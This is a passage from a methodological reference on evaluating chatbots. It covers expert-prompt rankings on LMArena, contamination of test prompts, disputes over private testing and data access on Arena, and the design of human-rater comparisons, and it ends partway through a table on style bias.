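| Prompts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 | Difference | Predicted win rate of Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1460 | 1465 | −5 | 49.3% |
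| Expert | 1545 | 1440 | +105 | 64.7% |

On general prompts, Grok and Opus were practically equal, with Grok slightly ahead. On expert prompts, Opus would win nearly two comparisons in three. Expert prompts made up only 5.5% of the total, so a margin of 14.7 percentage points on them adds only 0.8 points to the overall margin.

LMArena calls the change in a model's score from general to expert prompts its "expert advantage". The analysis reports, among others:

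| Model | Expert advantage |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, without reasoning | +85 |
| Qwen3, best reasoning version | +64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | +57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | +52 |
| Grok 4 | +22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +9 |
| o1-preview, an early reasoning model | −11 |
| Grok 4.1 | −25 |
| GPT-4o, several versions | −29 to −39 |
| Gemma, Google's open models | −33 to −70 |

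The median was +15 for the 42 reasoning models and −9 for the 97 others. Anthropic had the highest company average, at +22, and Google had the lowest, at −15, partly because of its Gemma models. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, averaged +14, while xAI, DeepSeek and OpenAI were all within 3 points of zero. Reasoning did not guarantee a gain, as o1-preview shows, and Opus 4.5 gained more with reasoning off.

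Opus had the largest advantage of all 139 models, so its contrast with Grok is an extreme example of what an ordinary ranking can miss. The 24 points between the two medians correspond to a win rate of only about 53%. Chance is unlikely to explain the 105 points, however. In the November expert ranking, the 95% intervals of the top 30 models ranged from ±12 to ±36. Even if both models had intervals of ±36, the interval for their difference would be about ±51.

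The cause of the gap is harder to identify. Arena's visitors vote on their own prompts, so the raters changed along with the prompts. People who write expert prompts probably know more about the subject and notice more errors, and LMArena attributes the sharper differences to experts' higher standards. Nobody verified that these raters were experts, since the label depends only on the prompt. Mathematics and engineering also make up a larger share of expert prompts, and Claude models already led Arena's mathematics category. Difficulty, raters and subject could each explain part of the gap. Having one group of experts judge both models' answers to ordinary and expert prompts from the same field would help separate these effects.

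LMArena published the analysis of its own product, and outside evidence is limited. The company did compare its expert ranking with GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional tasks from many occupations. The two rankings were broadly similar, with Claude Opus 4.1 first and GPT-4o last, but they shared only a handful of models and placed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in opposite orders.

### Are hard prompts a fair test?

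An objection to testing only with hard prompts is that most people don't ask expert questions. Someone who wants a recipe or a polite email gains nothing from Opus's lead on expert prompts, and voters liked Grok at least as much as Opus on Arena's general mix of requests. Such a test wouldn't measure how well the models handle everyday requests.

A second objection is that selecting hard prompts can bias the comparison. Suppose two models, A and B, each answer 700 of 1,000 prompts correctly, and their errors are independent. If an evaluator looking for hard prompts keeps the 300 that A got wrong, B will score about 210 on them and A will score zero, even though the models are equally good. Choosing prompts on which the two models' answers diverge is fairer, because it doesn't favour either model in advance, but it can still exaggerate the difference between them. Boubdir and colleagues warn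 that their prompt ranking may over-represent certain challenges, and they recommend using it to decide which prompts to judge first rather than which to leave out. Ghosh and colleagues also advise against discarding prompts with low separability. They suggest giving more weight to prompts with higher separability or sampling from every level.

The simplest reply to the first objection is to report both results. "Even on ordinary prompts, 65% on expert prompts" is more informative than either figure alone. Readers can then weight the two by their own use. In the Arena example, if expert prompts make up 5.5% of the total and the overall margin is −0.7 points, the margin on all the other prompts must be about −1.6. For someone whose requests are half expert and half ordinary, Opus's expected margin is

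0.5 × 14.7 + 0.5 × (−1.6) ≈ 6.5 points

or a win rate of about 57%.

Weighting prompts differently can change which model ranks first. When LMArena recalculated its ranking in November 2025 so that the eight largest occupational fields counted equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1450, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning at 1439. On expert prompts, Sonnet led 1501 to 1465, though the models' confidence intervals overlapped in both cases.

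An evaluator can also get both figures from a single test by drawing hard prompts more often than they occur in real use and then counting each judgment on them for less. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues multiply the evidence from each prompt by p/q, where p is its share of real use and q its share of the test. In the example at the start of this section, the separating prompts make up 10% of use. If they make up half the test, each judgment on them gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each of the others gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted win rate is

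0.5 × 0.2 × 70% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 50% = 52%

which is the figure for ordinary use, while the unweighted results still show the 70% on hard prompts. The price is some precision. With the same number of judgments, the standard error of the 52% is about 30% larger than if the test had followed real use, because fewer judgments went to the ordinary prompts. With their stopping rule, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues can also limit the risk of naming the wrong winner, and that limit holds even if the method for finding separating prompts works badly.

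Selection bias needs a different remedy, choosing the prompts without using the models under comparison. Arena-Hard does this by scoring only the text of the prompt. Sedoc and Ungar tested their chosen prompts on a comparison they had not used to choose them. An evaluator can likewise pick prompts on which two other models differ and finalize the list before the test begins. Those models should be close in ability to the ones being compared, or the prompts will be too easy or too hard. They should also come from different families than the compared models, since closely related models tend to make the same mistakes and would reintroduce the bias.

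## Keeping out prompts the models have seen or been tuned for

A hard prompt separates two models only if both have to work out the answer. Suppose A gets 80% of new questions right and B gets 50%, a gap of 30 points. If B met half of the test's questions during training and remembers all the answers, its score rises to

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

and the gap shrinks to 5 points. On a test of 300 questions, a gap of 30 points is about eight standard errors. A gap of 5 points is about one and a half, which could easily be chance. If B had memorised 60% of the questions, the two models would tie.

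Contamination can hide part of the gap between two models even when both have seen the same questions. If both had memorised the same half of the test, A would score 90% and B 75%, a gap of 15 points, which is half its true size. If only A had memorised that half, the gap would grow to 40 points. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, cites evidence that contamination affects larger models more than smaller ones, so an evaluator can't assume it favours the weaker model.

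### How prompts become familiar

*Contamination* is the presence of test prompts, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. The simplest case is exact leakage, when web pages gathered for training include a benchmark's published questions and answers. Paraphrases are harder to spot. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points to blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions, which can preserve a problem's structure while changing its wording.

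A model can also have an advantage on a prompt that was never in its training data if it was trained on thousands of similar questions. That training gives it a real capability, but perhaps a narrower one than the test is supposed to measure. For example, the imitation models of 2023 improved on factual questions when their training covered that format. A company can also tune a model to a test on purpose, by training it on the kinds of prompts the test contains or by releasing whichever version scores best.

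### How much exposure changes a score

You can know that a model has seen a question without knowing how much that helped it. To measure the effect, Singh (2026) created 2,048 programming tasks in *LeakScale* that no model could solve by ability alone. Each task offered four options, and the right one depended on an arbitrary code whose meaning the task didn't give. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model for each programming language, teaching each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks. Singh could then try every task on one copy that had seen its answer and one that hadn't.

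| Model and language | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain, same wording | Gain, paraphrased | Gain, restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Without the answers, the models were guessing. Paraphrasing a task hardly reduced the benefit of having seen it, and restructuring it reduced the average gain only from 6.3 points to about 4. Ordinary questions may offer more protection, because they have no unique code that a model could recognise.

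The size of the gains depends on the experiment's design. Each copy saw each of its answers 64 times, but Singh then applied the fine-tuning at less than half strength. The gains also varied more than threefold, so there is no standard amount to subtract from a contaminated score. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) similarly reports that suspicious gains were widespread but uneven in an audit of several models, so two models with similar scores may not deserve the same trust.

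### Detecting contamination

The usual filter searches the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test, so it can miss paraphrased questions. A test question might be "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in total?" The training data might contain "Before noon, a bakery sold a dozen loaves; after noon it sold 50% of that number. What was the day's total?" The answer to both is 18, but they don't share even three consecutive words.

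In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang and colleagues (2023) showed that a model with 13 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on several benchmarks after training on reworded test questions. They proposed a filter that finds the training texts closest in meaning to a test question, then has a language model decide whether any of them is the same question reworded. In two public collections of training data, they found overlaps with 8–18% of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

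Both filters need access to the training data, which companies seldom give. Other methods use the probabilities that the model assigns to words. One checks whether the wording of a test question is unusually probable. Another compares the probability of a benchmark's questions in their published order with their probability in random orders. If the published order is more probable, that suggests the model has seen the file. Many commercial chatbots don't reveal these probabilities. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, later training on human feedback can also erase the signals these methods rely on.

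### New twins of an old test

An evaluator who can't inspect the training data can write a new test that matches the old one in style and difficulty. In the example above, A would score 80% on both versions, while B would fall from 75% to 50%. The drop shows how much of B's score came from familiarity with the old test.

Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2024) built a twin of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The twin, GSM1k, had about 1,200 problems written by people. Some models scored up to 8% lower on it than on GSM8K, but the leading models of the time showed little difference. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text, which suggests that they had partly memorised it.

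Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Scores fell when only the numbers changed, though only slightly for the strongest models. When the researchers added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't, scores fell by up to 65%.

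These drops are weaker evidence of memorisation than those on GSM1k, because new numbers can make the arithmetic harder and an irrelevant clause tests whether a model is easily distracted. Both tests are too easy to show differences between today's leading models, but the same methods work with harder questions.

### Private and dated tests

A dated test uses only questions written after the models' training data was collected. Singh cites LiveBench, which regularly adds recent questions with objectively checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench, which does the same for programming. The evaluator has to replace the questions as new models appear, so scores from different months may not be comparable. Chatbots that can search the web may also find the published answers, so the evaluator should turn search off or use questions that aren't online.

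A private test is not published, but running it on a commercial chatbot normally means sending the prompts to the company that operates the chatbot, which may keep them. An evaluator can ask for a contract that forbids the company from keeping the prompts, and can hold some back for the final comparison.

### Repeated prompts and unequal access on Arena

Chatbot Arena seemed well protected because visitors wrote new prompts every day. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) questioned this after a study of two million comparisons and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its competitors.

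Prompts newly submitted to the site often repeated earlier ones. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models received through the site, removing duplicates within each month eliminated about 20% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared word for word in January, or about 9% counting near-duplicates. A company with many of one month's prompts therefore already had some of the prompts that would be used to test its models the next month.

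Access to those prompts was uneven. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the comparisons, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, ever exceeded 3.3%. Companies that ran their own models could record every prompt those models received, but others could request only 20% of the data on theirs.

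Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of comparisons, not 8.8%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately from open-weight ones. Their shares for the two groups, 8.9% and 29.7%, add up to 38.6%. Arena also said that it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. If the mix of prompts later changes, a retired model's score still reflects the old mix. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through such a change altered the final ranking.

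### Does training on Arena data help?

To measure how much training on Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. A 50% win rate meant parity, so the study either counted a tie as half a win for each model or excluded it.

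| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted to Arena rather than improved in general.

Arena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts with a model as judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would respond the same way. The MMLU comparison also has a weakness, because practice in answering real users' requests might improve answers to such requests from any source without adding the knowledge that MMLU tests. Open-ended prompts from another source would have been a better check. The experiment does show that access to this data can produce a large gain on Arena-like prompts, which is enough to make a comparison unfair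 if only one company has the data.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues sampled 5,864 comparisons on the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 unreleased models from Meta, which was preparing to launch Llama 4, as well as 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. The attributions rely on the models' own answers, so some may be wrong. A company could see the private scores of all its variants and release only the best one.

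Selecting the best score inflates it even if the variants are identical. Each measured score is the true score plus some luck, and the highest of several scores probably belongs to a variant that was lucky. The expected inflation is the standard error of a score times a factor that grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56 for two to 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. If there are no ties and the opponents are equally strong, the inflation in rating points is roughly:

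| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

If a third of the votes are ties, the last figure drops to about 12 points, close to Arena's own estimate of 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. This bias is small, but the top models are often only a few points apart.

Singh and colleagues' simulation gave much larger estimates, about 50 points for 20 variants in their main text and about 100 points for 10 in their summary of findings. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending Arena's method, argues that the original simulation confused luck with real differences between variants. The effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in, and a benchmark is partly meant to identify the variant that is really better.

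Singh and colleagues also tried it on the site itself. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were compatible with equal quality. This doesn't answer the objection, because a company that published only the 1069 would still have gained from luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a difference of more than two standard errors, so some of that gap was probably real.

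Choosing the variant that scores best on Arena also causes a problem when the variants really differ, because the one voters like most may not be the most capable. More votes remove the luck from its score, but not the effect of having chosen it to please those voters.

### What Arena changed

Arena denied that private testing had been a secret policy. Its March rules (LMSYS, 2024) did allow companies to test unreleased models anonymously, withdraw them and receive the results privately. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that companies could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had been unclear about this.

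The current rules are in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April. They adopt some of the recommendations that Singh and colleagues made:

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all variants, including private ones | Only the company receives the results for unreleased models |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several, with no fixed limit |
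| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Usually equal chances, but more for new and leading models |
| Disclose which models have been retired | A public list |

When Arena has tested a model before release, it now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This reduces the inflation from luck, but if the earlier votes still count, 3,000 new votes on top of 3,000 old ones would only halve it. If a model appears on the site before its general release, the company must also confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. This rule is meant to prevent a repeat of Llama 4, when Meta's ranked version differed from the one it released. Arena still gives companies conversation data from tests of unreleased models to help them improve those models, so companies with this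 access still have an advantage.

Arena also earns money from companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025, it began selling detailed evaluations, based on its users' feedback, to AI developers and other businesses. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that these sales had brought annualized revenue to $100 million by June 2026. By October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

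LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method, whether or not their developers were customers, and there is no evidence that payment has changed a score. But customers buy information about what LMArena's users prefer, and those users also decide the public ranking. A developer could use that information to make a model more useful or just to win more votes.

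## Running the comparison with human raters

Once the prompts are ready, human raters judge the chatbots' answers. Who the raters are, what they see and what they are asked all affect which differences they detect.

### Whom to recruit

Ratings are most informative about people who resemble the raters. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) measured how much this matters. For their HUMAINE project, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The researchers recruited from 22 groups that differed in country, age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match census figures.

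Model rankings varied most with the raters' age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, but Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18–34. Magistral Medium ranked fifth among Americans aged 55 and over, and in Britain it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups.

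A shift of 2.8 places may not mean much, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and a small change in score could move one past several others. Chance probably explains some of the movement, but it would also have affected the figures for ethnicity and politics, which are only about half as large. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells access to samples like this one, so the company benefits from a finding that such samples matter. They have published the data, so others can check it.

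Raters on public websites are a narrower group. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes from users of the company's own chat application. Their median age was 31, about 89% had a college education and only 7% were 55 or older. A sample that mirrors the population isn't necessarily expert, though, and will miss errors that most people would miss.

### Who writes the prompts

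HUMAINE participants chose their own topics. People know what they want from their own questions and often know something about the subject, but the evaluator can't control how hard the questions are. A language model classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking and only 2.4% as technical assistance. It also labelled the user's goal as achieved in 92.6% of them, so raters had few failures to notice.

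Assigned prompts let the evaluator use hard questions and check the answers in advance, but raters may not understand or care about the questions. One compromise is to let raters choose from a list of hard prompts in a field they know.

### Reading a conversation or taking part in one

A chatbot may give a good first answer and then repeat or contradict itself, so one answer is not enough to test how it handles a conversation. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) proposed a fairly cheap method in *ACUTE-EVAL*. People chat with each model, then raters read two complete conversations side by side, one from each model, and pick the better chatbot. The evaluator can reuse the conversations when a new model appears.

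Having each model talk to itself is cheaper still. In a test of seven chatbots, this produced the same ranking as conversations with people, except that one model fell from fourth place to last because its conversations with itself quickly broke down. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), the paper on Facebook's BlenderBot, used self-chat for some early design choices and conversations with people for the final comparison.

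Raters can ask a follow-up question that would expose a mistake only if they talk to the chatbot themselves, but live conversations vary more than written ones they just read. An earlier study had needed thousands of live conversations to get statistically significant results, so Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020) had raters compare single replies instead in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*.

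The evaluator also has to decide how the conversations continue after the first answer. In HUMAINE, each message from the user went to both models, for at least three turns. Petrova and colleagues chose this rule to keep the conversations comparable. Otherwise, if one model gave a brief fact and the other a long tutorial, the user would ask them different things next and would soon be comparing two different conversations.

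Requiring raters to send both chatbots the same messages can make differences between them harder to detect. Suppose a tenant asks two chatbots for a letter ending her lease. Chatbot A asks when the lease began, while chatbot B writes the letter immediately and gets the notice period wrong. Normally, she would answer A's question and correct B's mistake. If she has to send both the same message, B gets the date without asking for it, and A receives a correction for an error it didn't make. This reduces both the advantage A gains from its good question and the disadvantage B suffers from its mistake.

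HUMAINE therefore shows how models respond to the same series of messages, but it is weaker evidence of how well each model handles a conversation of its own. One of its questions was about how smoothly and adaptively each model interacted, the quality the rule is most likely to distort.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tried another solution. Raters chose between two answers at every turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. Each design hides something:

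| Design | What it keeps equal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Both models receive the same messages | The user's side of the conversation | How well a model handles replies meant for it alone |
| The conversation continues from the preferred answer | Everything before the current turn | How a model's early mistakes affect its later answers |
| Each model has a separate conversation | Only the task, if the evaluator sets one | Small differences, because the conversations also vary by chance |

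If follow-up matters, the evaluator can use shared messages for most of the test and add a smaller set of separate conversations about the same tasks, with the order of the models randomised.

### Judging each turn or the whole conversation

Smith and colleagues also tested which protocols could detect differences they expected between models. They compared BlenderBot, with 2.7 billion parameters, with three other models: the same model without a minimum answer length, a version with a thirtieth of the parameters, and a version without training on dialogue. Each conversation had six turns per speaker. The table shows BlenderBot's win rates for overall preference. Raters who compared two models had to choose one. When raters scored each model separately, the researchers estimated how often BlenderBot's rating would be higher than the other model's.

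| Rival | Choose an answer each turn | Compare whole conversations with people | Compare whole self-chats | Rate one model each turn | Rate one model at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| One-thirtieth the size | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| No dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

No protocol was best for all three comparisons. The model without dialogue training often gave replies that made little sense in context, and Smith and colleagues suggest that this is most obvious to someone taking part in the conversation. Differences in length are easier to see when two whole conversations are side by side.

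A protocol that is sensitive to one kind of difference between chatbots may still miss differences in capability. When raters compared whole conversations, BlenderBot's win rate was 77–82% against a copy of itself that differed only in answer length, but 55–56% against a model a thirtieth of its size. However, the smaller model may have been nearly as good at small talk, and an earlier study using self-chats had found no significant difference between the two.

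The figures for choosing an answer each turn also look more decisive than the underlying votes. Smith and colleagues left out the first turn and counted a conversation as a win for the model that won most of the other five. If a model has a 60% chance of winning each turn, independently of the others, it will win 68% of such conversations. Counting the turns individually lowers the 93% in the table to 82% and the 74% to 67%. It also gives more data points, and Smith and colleagues found that it needed fewer conversations to reach statistical significance.

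One reason to leave out the first turn is that BlenderBot won it only 26% of the time against the smaller model, perhaps because it began with "Hi" or "Hello" less often. Excluding greetings is reasonable, but evaluators should decide to do so before seeing the results. When raters scored a whole conversation, their final scores were more closely related to their ratings of the later turns, so a late mistake may count for more than an early one.

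### Comparing pairs or rating models separately

Pairwise comparisons avoid differences in how raters use a scale, and they are sometimes more sensitive than separate ratings. In conversations about Wikipedia topics, Li, Weston and Roller's pairwise method found significant differences in 8 of 10 pairings, compared with 6 for separate ratings from an earlier study. But in Smith and colleagues' experiment, separate ratings were slightly better at detecting the difference in model size.

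Smith and colleagues found that separate ratings depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because different crowdworkers were available, so they had all four models rated at the same time. An evaluator who collects ratings for one chatbot in March and another in June could mistake a change in the raters for a difference between the models.

### Wording the question

Li, Weston and Roller tested 13 questions on conversations between a person and a weak chatbot. When they asked "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?", 69.6% of raters gave the most common answer. Agreement rose to 86.7% when they asked raters to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to pick the interesting one. But with only about 20 raters per question, the standard error of this 17-point difference is about 13 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Agreement also doesn't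 prove that a question measures the right thing, since raters can all prefer the longer answer.

HUMAINE participants answered five questions about each pair of models. They chose a tie only 10% of the time when asked for an overall winner, but 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Few people raise a safety issue when they choose their own topic, so participants had little to judge, and the ties don't show that the models were equally trustworthy. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing such qualities with conversations designed to bring them up.

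Answers about task performance matter more for detecting capability than answers about the overall winner. Among participants aged 18–34, 32% of the judgments on task performance and reasoning were ties, compared with 9.7% of those on the overall winner. So in at least 22% of comparisons, these participants picked an overall winner even though they saw no difference in how well the models did the task. For those aged 55 and over, it was at least 26%. An evaluator who asks only for an overall winner can't tell these votes from votes based on capability.

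Asking raters more questions has limited value. In a pilot for HUMAINE, 514 people rated chatbots on 30 scales, but many of the ratings correlated so closely that the researchers reduced the scales to four. For a test of capability, it makes more sense to ask one question about correctness and another about overall preference. Raters can answer the first only if they can recognise errors.

### Offering a tie

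If raters have to pick a winner, those who see no difference may guess, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. Scale AI offers raters two kinds of tie, "both good" and "both bad", which help in choosing later prompts. Many "both good" votes suggest that the prompts were too easy, and many "both bad" votes suggest that they were too hard.

HUMAINE's overall tie rate of 10% is far below the 30–40% that Tang and colleagues found in public votes. Longer conversations may have given people more evidence to judge by, and paid participants may have tried harder to decide. HUMAINE's software favoured pairings with uncertain outcomes, which tend to be between similar models. These pairings should have produced more ties if ties came mainly from models of equal quality.

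### Hiding the names and randomising the order

Raters who know which company made an answer may judge the company, so the names should stay hidden until they have voted. A model's speed can also influence raters. HUMAINE and SEAL Showdown both displayed answers as the models generated them, and Showdown users tended to prefer the slower model even after a correction for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that users took the delay as a sign of careful thought, though something else about slower models could explain the preference. Showing the answers only once both are complete hides the difference in speed.

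The evaluator should also randomise which answer appears on the left. This stops a preference for one side from favouring either model, but the preference still weakens the test. If a tenth of raters always choose the left-hand answer and the rest prefer A 60% of the time, A's expected win rate is

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%

### Comparisons during ordinary chats

In SEAL Showdown, people use a chatbot of their choice and are occasionally invited to compare it with another. They can decline before seeing either answer, because people who could skip after reading might do so mainly when the answers seemed equally good. If they accept, their current model and the other model both answer the latest message, with the models' names hidden. The conversation then continues from the answer they prefer or, after a tie, from the current model's answer.

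The requests are therefore real and come with their context, but most are fairly easy. Only 12.4% were about coding and 4.0% needed reasoning, according to an automatic classification. Versions of Claude with extended reasoning beat those without it on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to give the extended-reasoning versions a consistent lead overall.

Arena's version compares two randomly chosen models instead of keeping the user's current model. According to Arena, the prompts in these comparisons are longer, harder and more often about coding than in its usual ones. Arena discards a comparison if the user skips the vote. If users skip mainly when they see no difference, most ties go uncounted, which would make the gaps between models look larger than in Arena's other votes.

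To correct for the biases in these votes, towards the left-hand answer and towards the organisation behind the earlier turns, Arena added terms to the Bradley–Terry model. On the scale from the start of this reference, the chance that the left-hand model wins becomes

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + b + c)/400))

where d is its lead in score, b is the advantage of being on the left, and c is the advantage of sharing an organisation with the earlier turns. If only the right-hand model shares it, c is negative. The program estimates b and c from the votes along with the scores. If b were 10 points, for example, the left-hand model would win 51.4% of comparisons between equal models when c is zero, and the program would not credit it with the extra 1.4 points.

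Such a correction removes only the average bias. Some of the advantage of coming from the same organisation may also be deserved. People who program with Claude may have chosen it because it suits their work, and another Claude model may suit it too. Removing this advantage makes sense for a general ranking, but an evaluator who wants to know what those programmers would prefer may want to keep it. SEAL Showdown makes a similar correction for the model already in use.

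### Checking the raters

Raters can disagree a great deal and still produce a reliable ranking. Lee and colleagues compared ten chatbots on a platform called ChatEval, usually with three crowdworkers judging each pair of replies. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored only 0.1 to 0.5. Yet many differences between the chatbots were statistically significant. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of picking the better model. Two raters will then agree only

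0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

of the time, hardly more than if both were guessing. But with 600 independent judgments, a win rate of 60% is about five standard errors above 50%.

A few careless raters can change the result of a comparison. In one, BlenderBot lost by 2% to a simple baseline model. Lee and colleagues found 54 judgments in favour of a clearly worse reply, all made by seven people who tended to disagree with the other raters. A comparison of this kind had about 600 judgments, so switching those 54 would have moved the difference between the two models by 18 percentage points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that, among the study's roughly one thousand raters, a few could look this bad by chance.

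Removing raters just because they disagree with the majority can make the result look more decisive than it is. Testing them on comparisons with a known answer is safer. Li, Weston and Roller first had raters compare a conversation between two people with one between a person and a weak chatbot, and excluded those who preferred the chatbot. They also limited how many comparisons each person could do. Smith and colleagues gave raters four practice pairs with obvious answers and two attempts to get them all right. HUMAINE used a language model to warn participants who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly, and removed them after three warnings. This affected fewer than 1.6% of participants.

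Asking raters for a short reason also helps, because it can reveal what they were judging. In Smith and colleagues' study, raters who preferred the version of BlenderBot with longer answers often used words like "detailed" and "longer" in their reasons.

### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

Some crowdworkers now have a chatbot do their work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 said they had noticed AI-generated answers, and 58 had used crowdworkers to evaluate model output.

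AI use depends heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in mid-2025. They estimated from copying, pasting and participants' own admissions that 8% of people on Prolific had used AI for written answers, compared with 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only about 50 people on each platform and no way to confirm individual cases, but the gap is too large to be chance. AI use also depends on the type of task. An earlier experiment, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that about a third of Prolific workers used AI when they had to summarise scientific abstracts.

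Rating two answers takes only a click, so these figures may not apply to it. In Xu and Malkin's study, only 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, which also takes only a click, compared with 91% of the others. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, so many of the suspected users may have used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest without reading.

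Careless clicking hides differences between chatbots. If 84% of raters chose at random and the rest preferred chatbot A 60% of the time, A would win less than 52% of comparisons. Raters who ask a chatbot which answer is better cause a different problem, because the evaluator is then using a model judge without knowing it. If many raters ask the same chatbot, they will also tend to make the same mistakes. Comparisons with a known answer will catch people who click at random, but probably not those who let a capable chatbot choose.

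Precautions against workers using AI help only partly. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that, in the summarising task, asking workers directly not to use AI and showing them the text as an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Suspected AI users took no less time than other participants, so excluding the fastest would have missed many of them.

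Fair pay isn't enough either. Xu and Malkin paid the equivalent of $15 an hour on both platforms and still found the tenfold difference. HUMAINE paid £9 an hour, the rate Prolific recommends, or £2.25 for a task that took a median of about 15 minutes. Neither study varied the hourly rate, so neither shows whether higher pay would improve the ratings. But an evaluator who pays per comparison should at least base the fee on how long careful reading takes, because a low fee rewards people for skimming.

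## Correcting for raters who reward style over accuracy

Raters who read every answer carefully can still prefer a wrong one, because style is easier to notice than errors. The experiment with imitation models did not establish how many errors the crowdworkers had overlooked, but later experiments measured this directly.

### Raters miss more errors in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of answers while keeping the tasks the same. Five models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions told them to sound authoritative, cautious, simple or complex, and some answers had no such instruction. Crowdworkers then checked each answer for seven kinds of error, with advice to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves.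 Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
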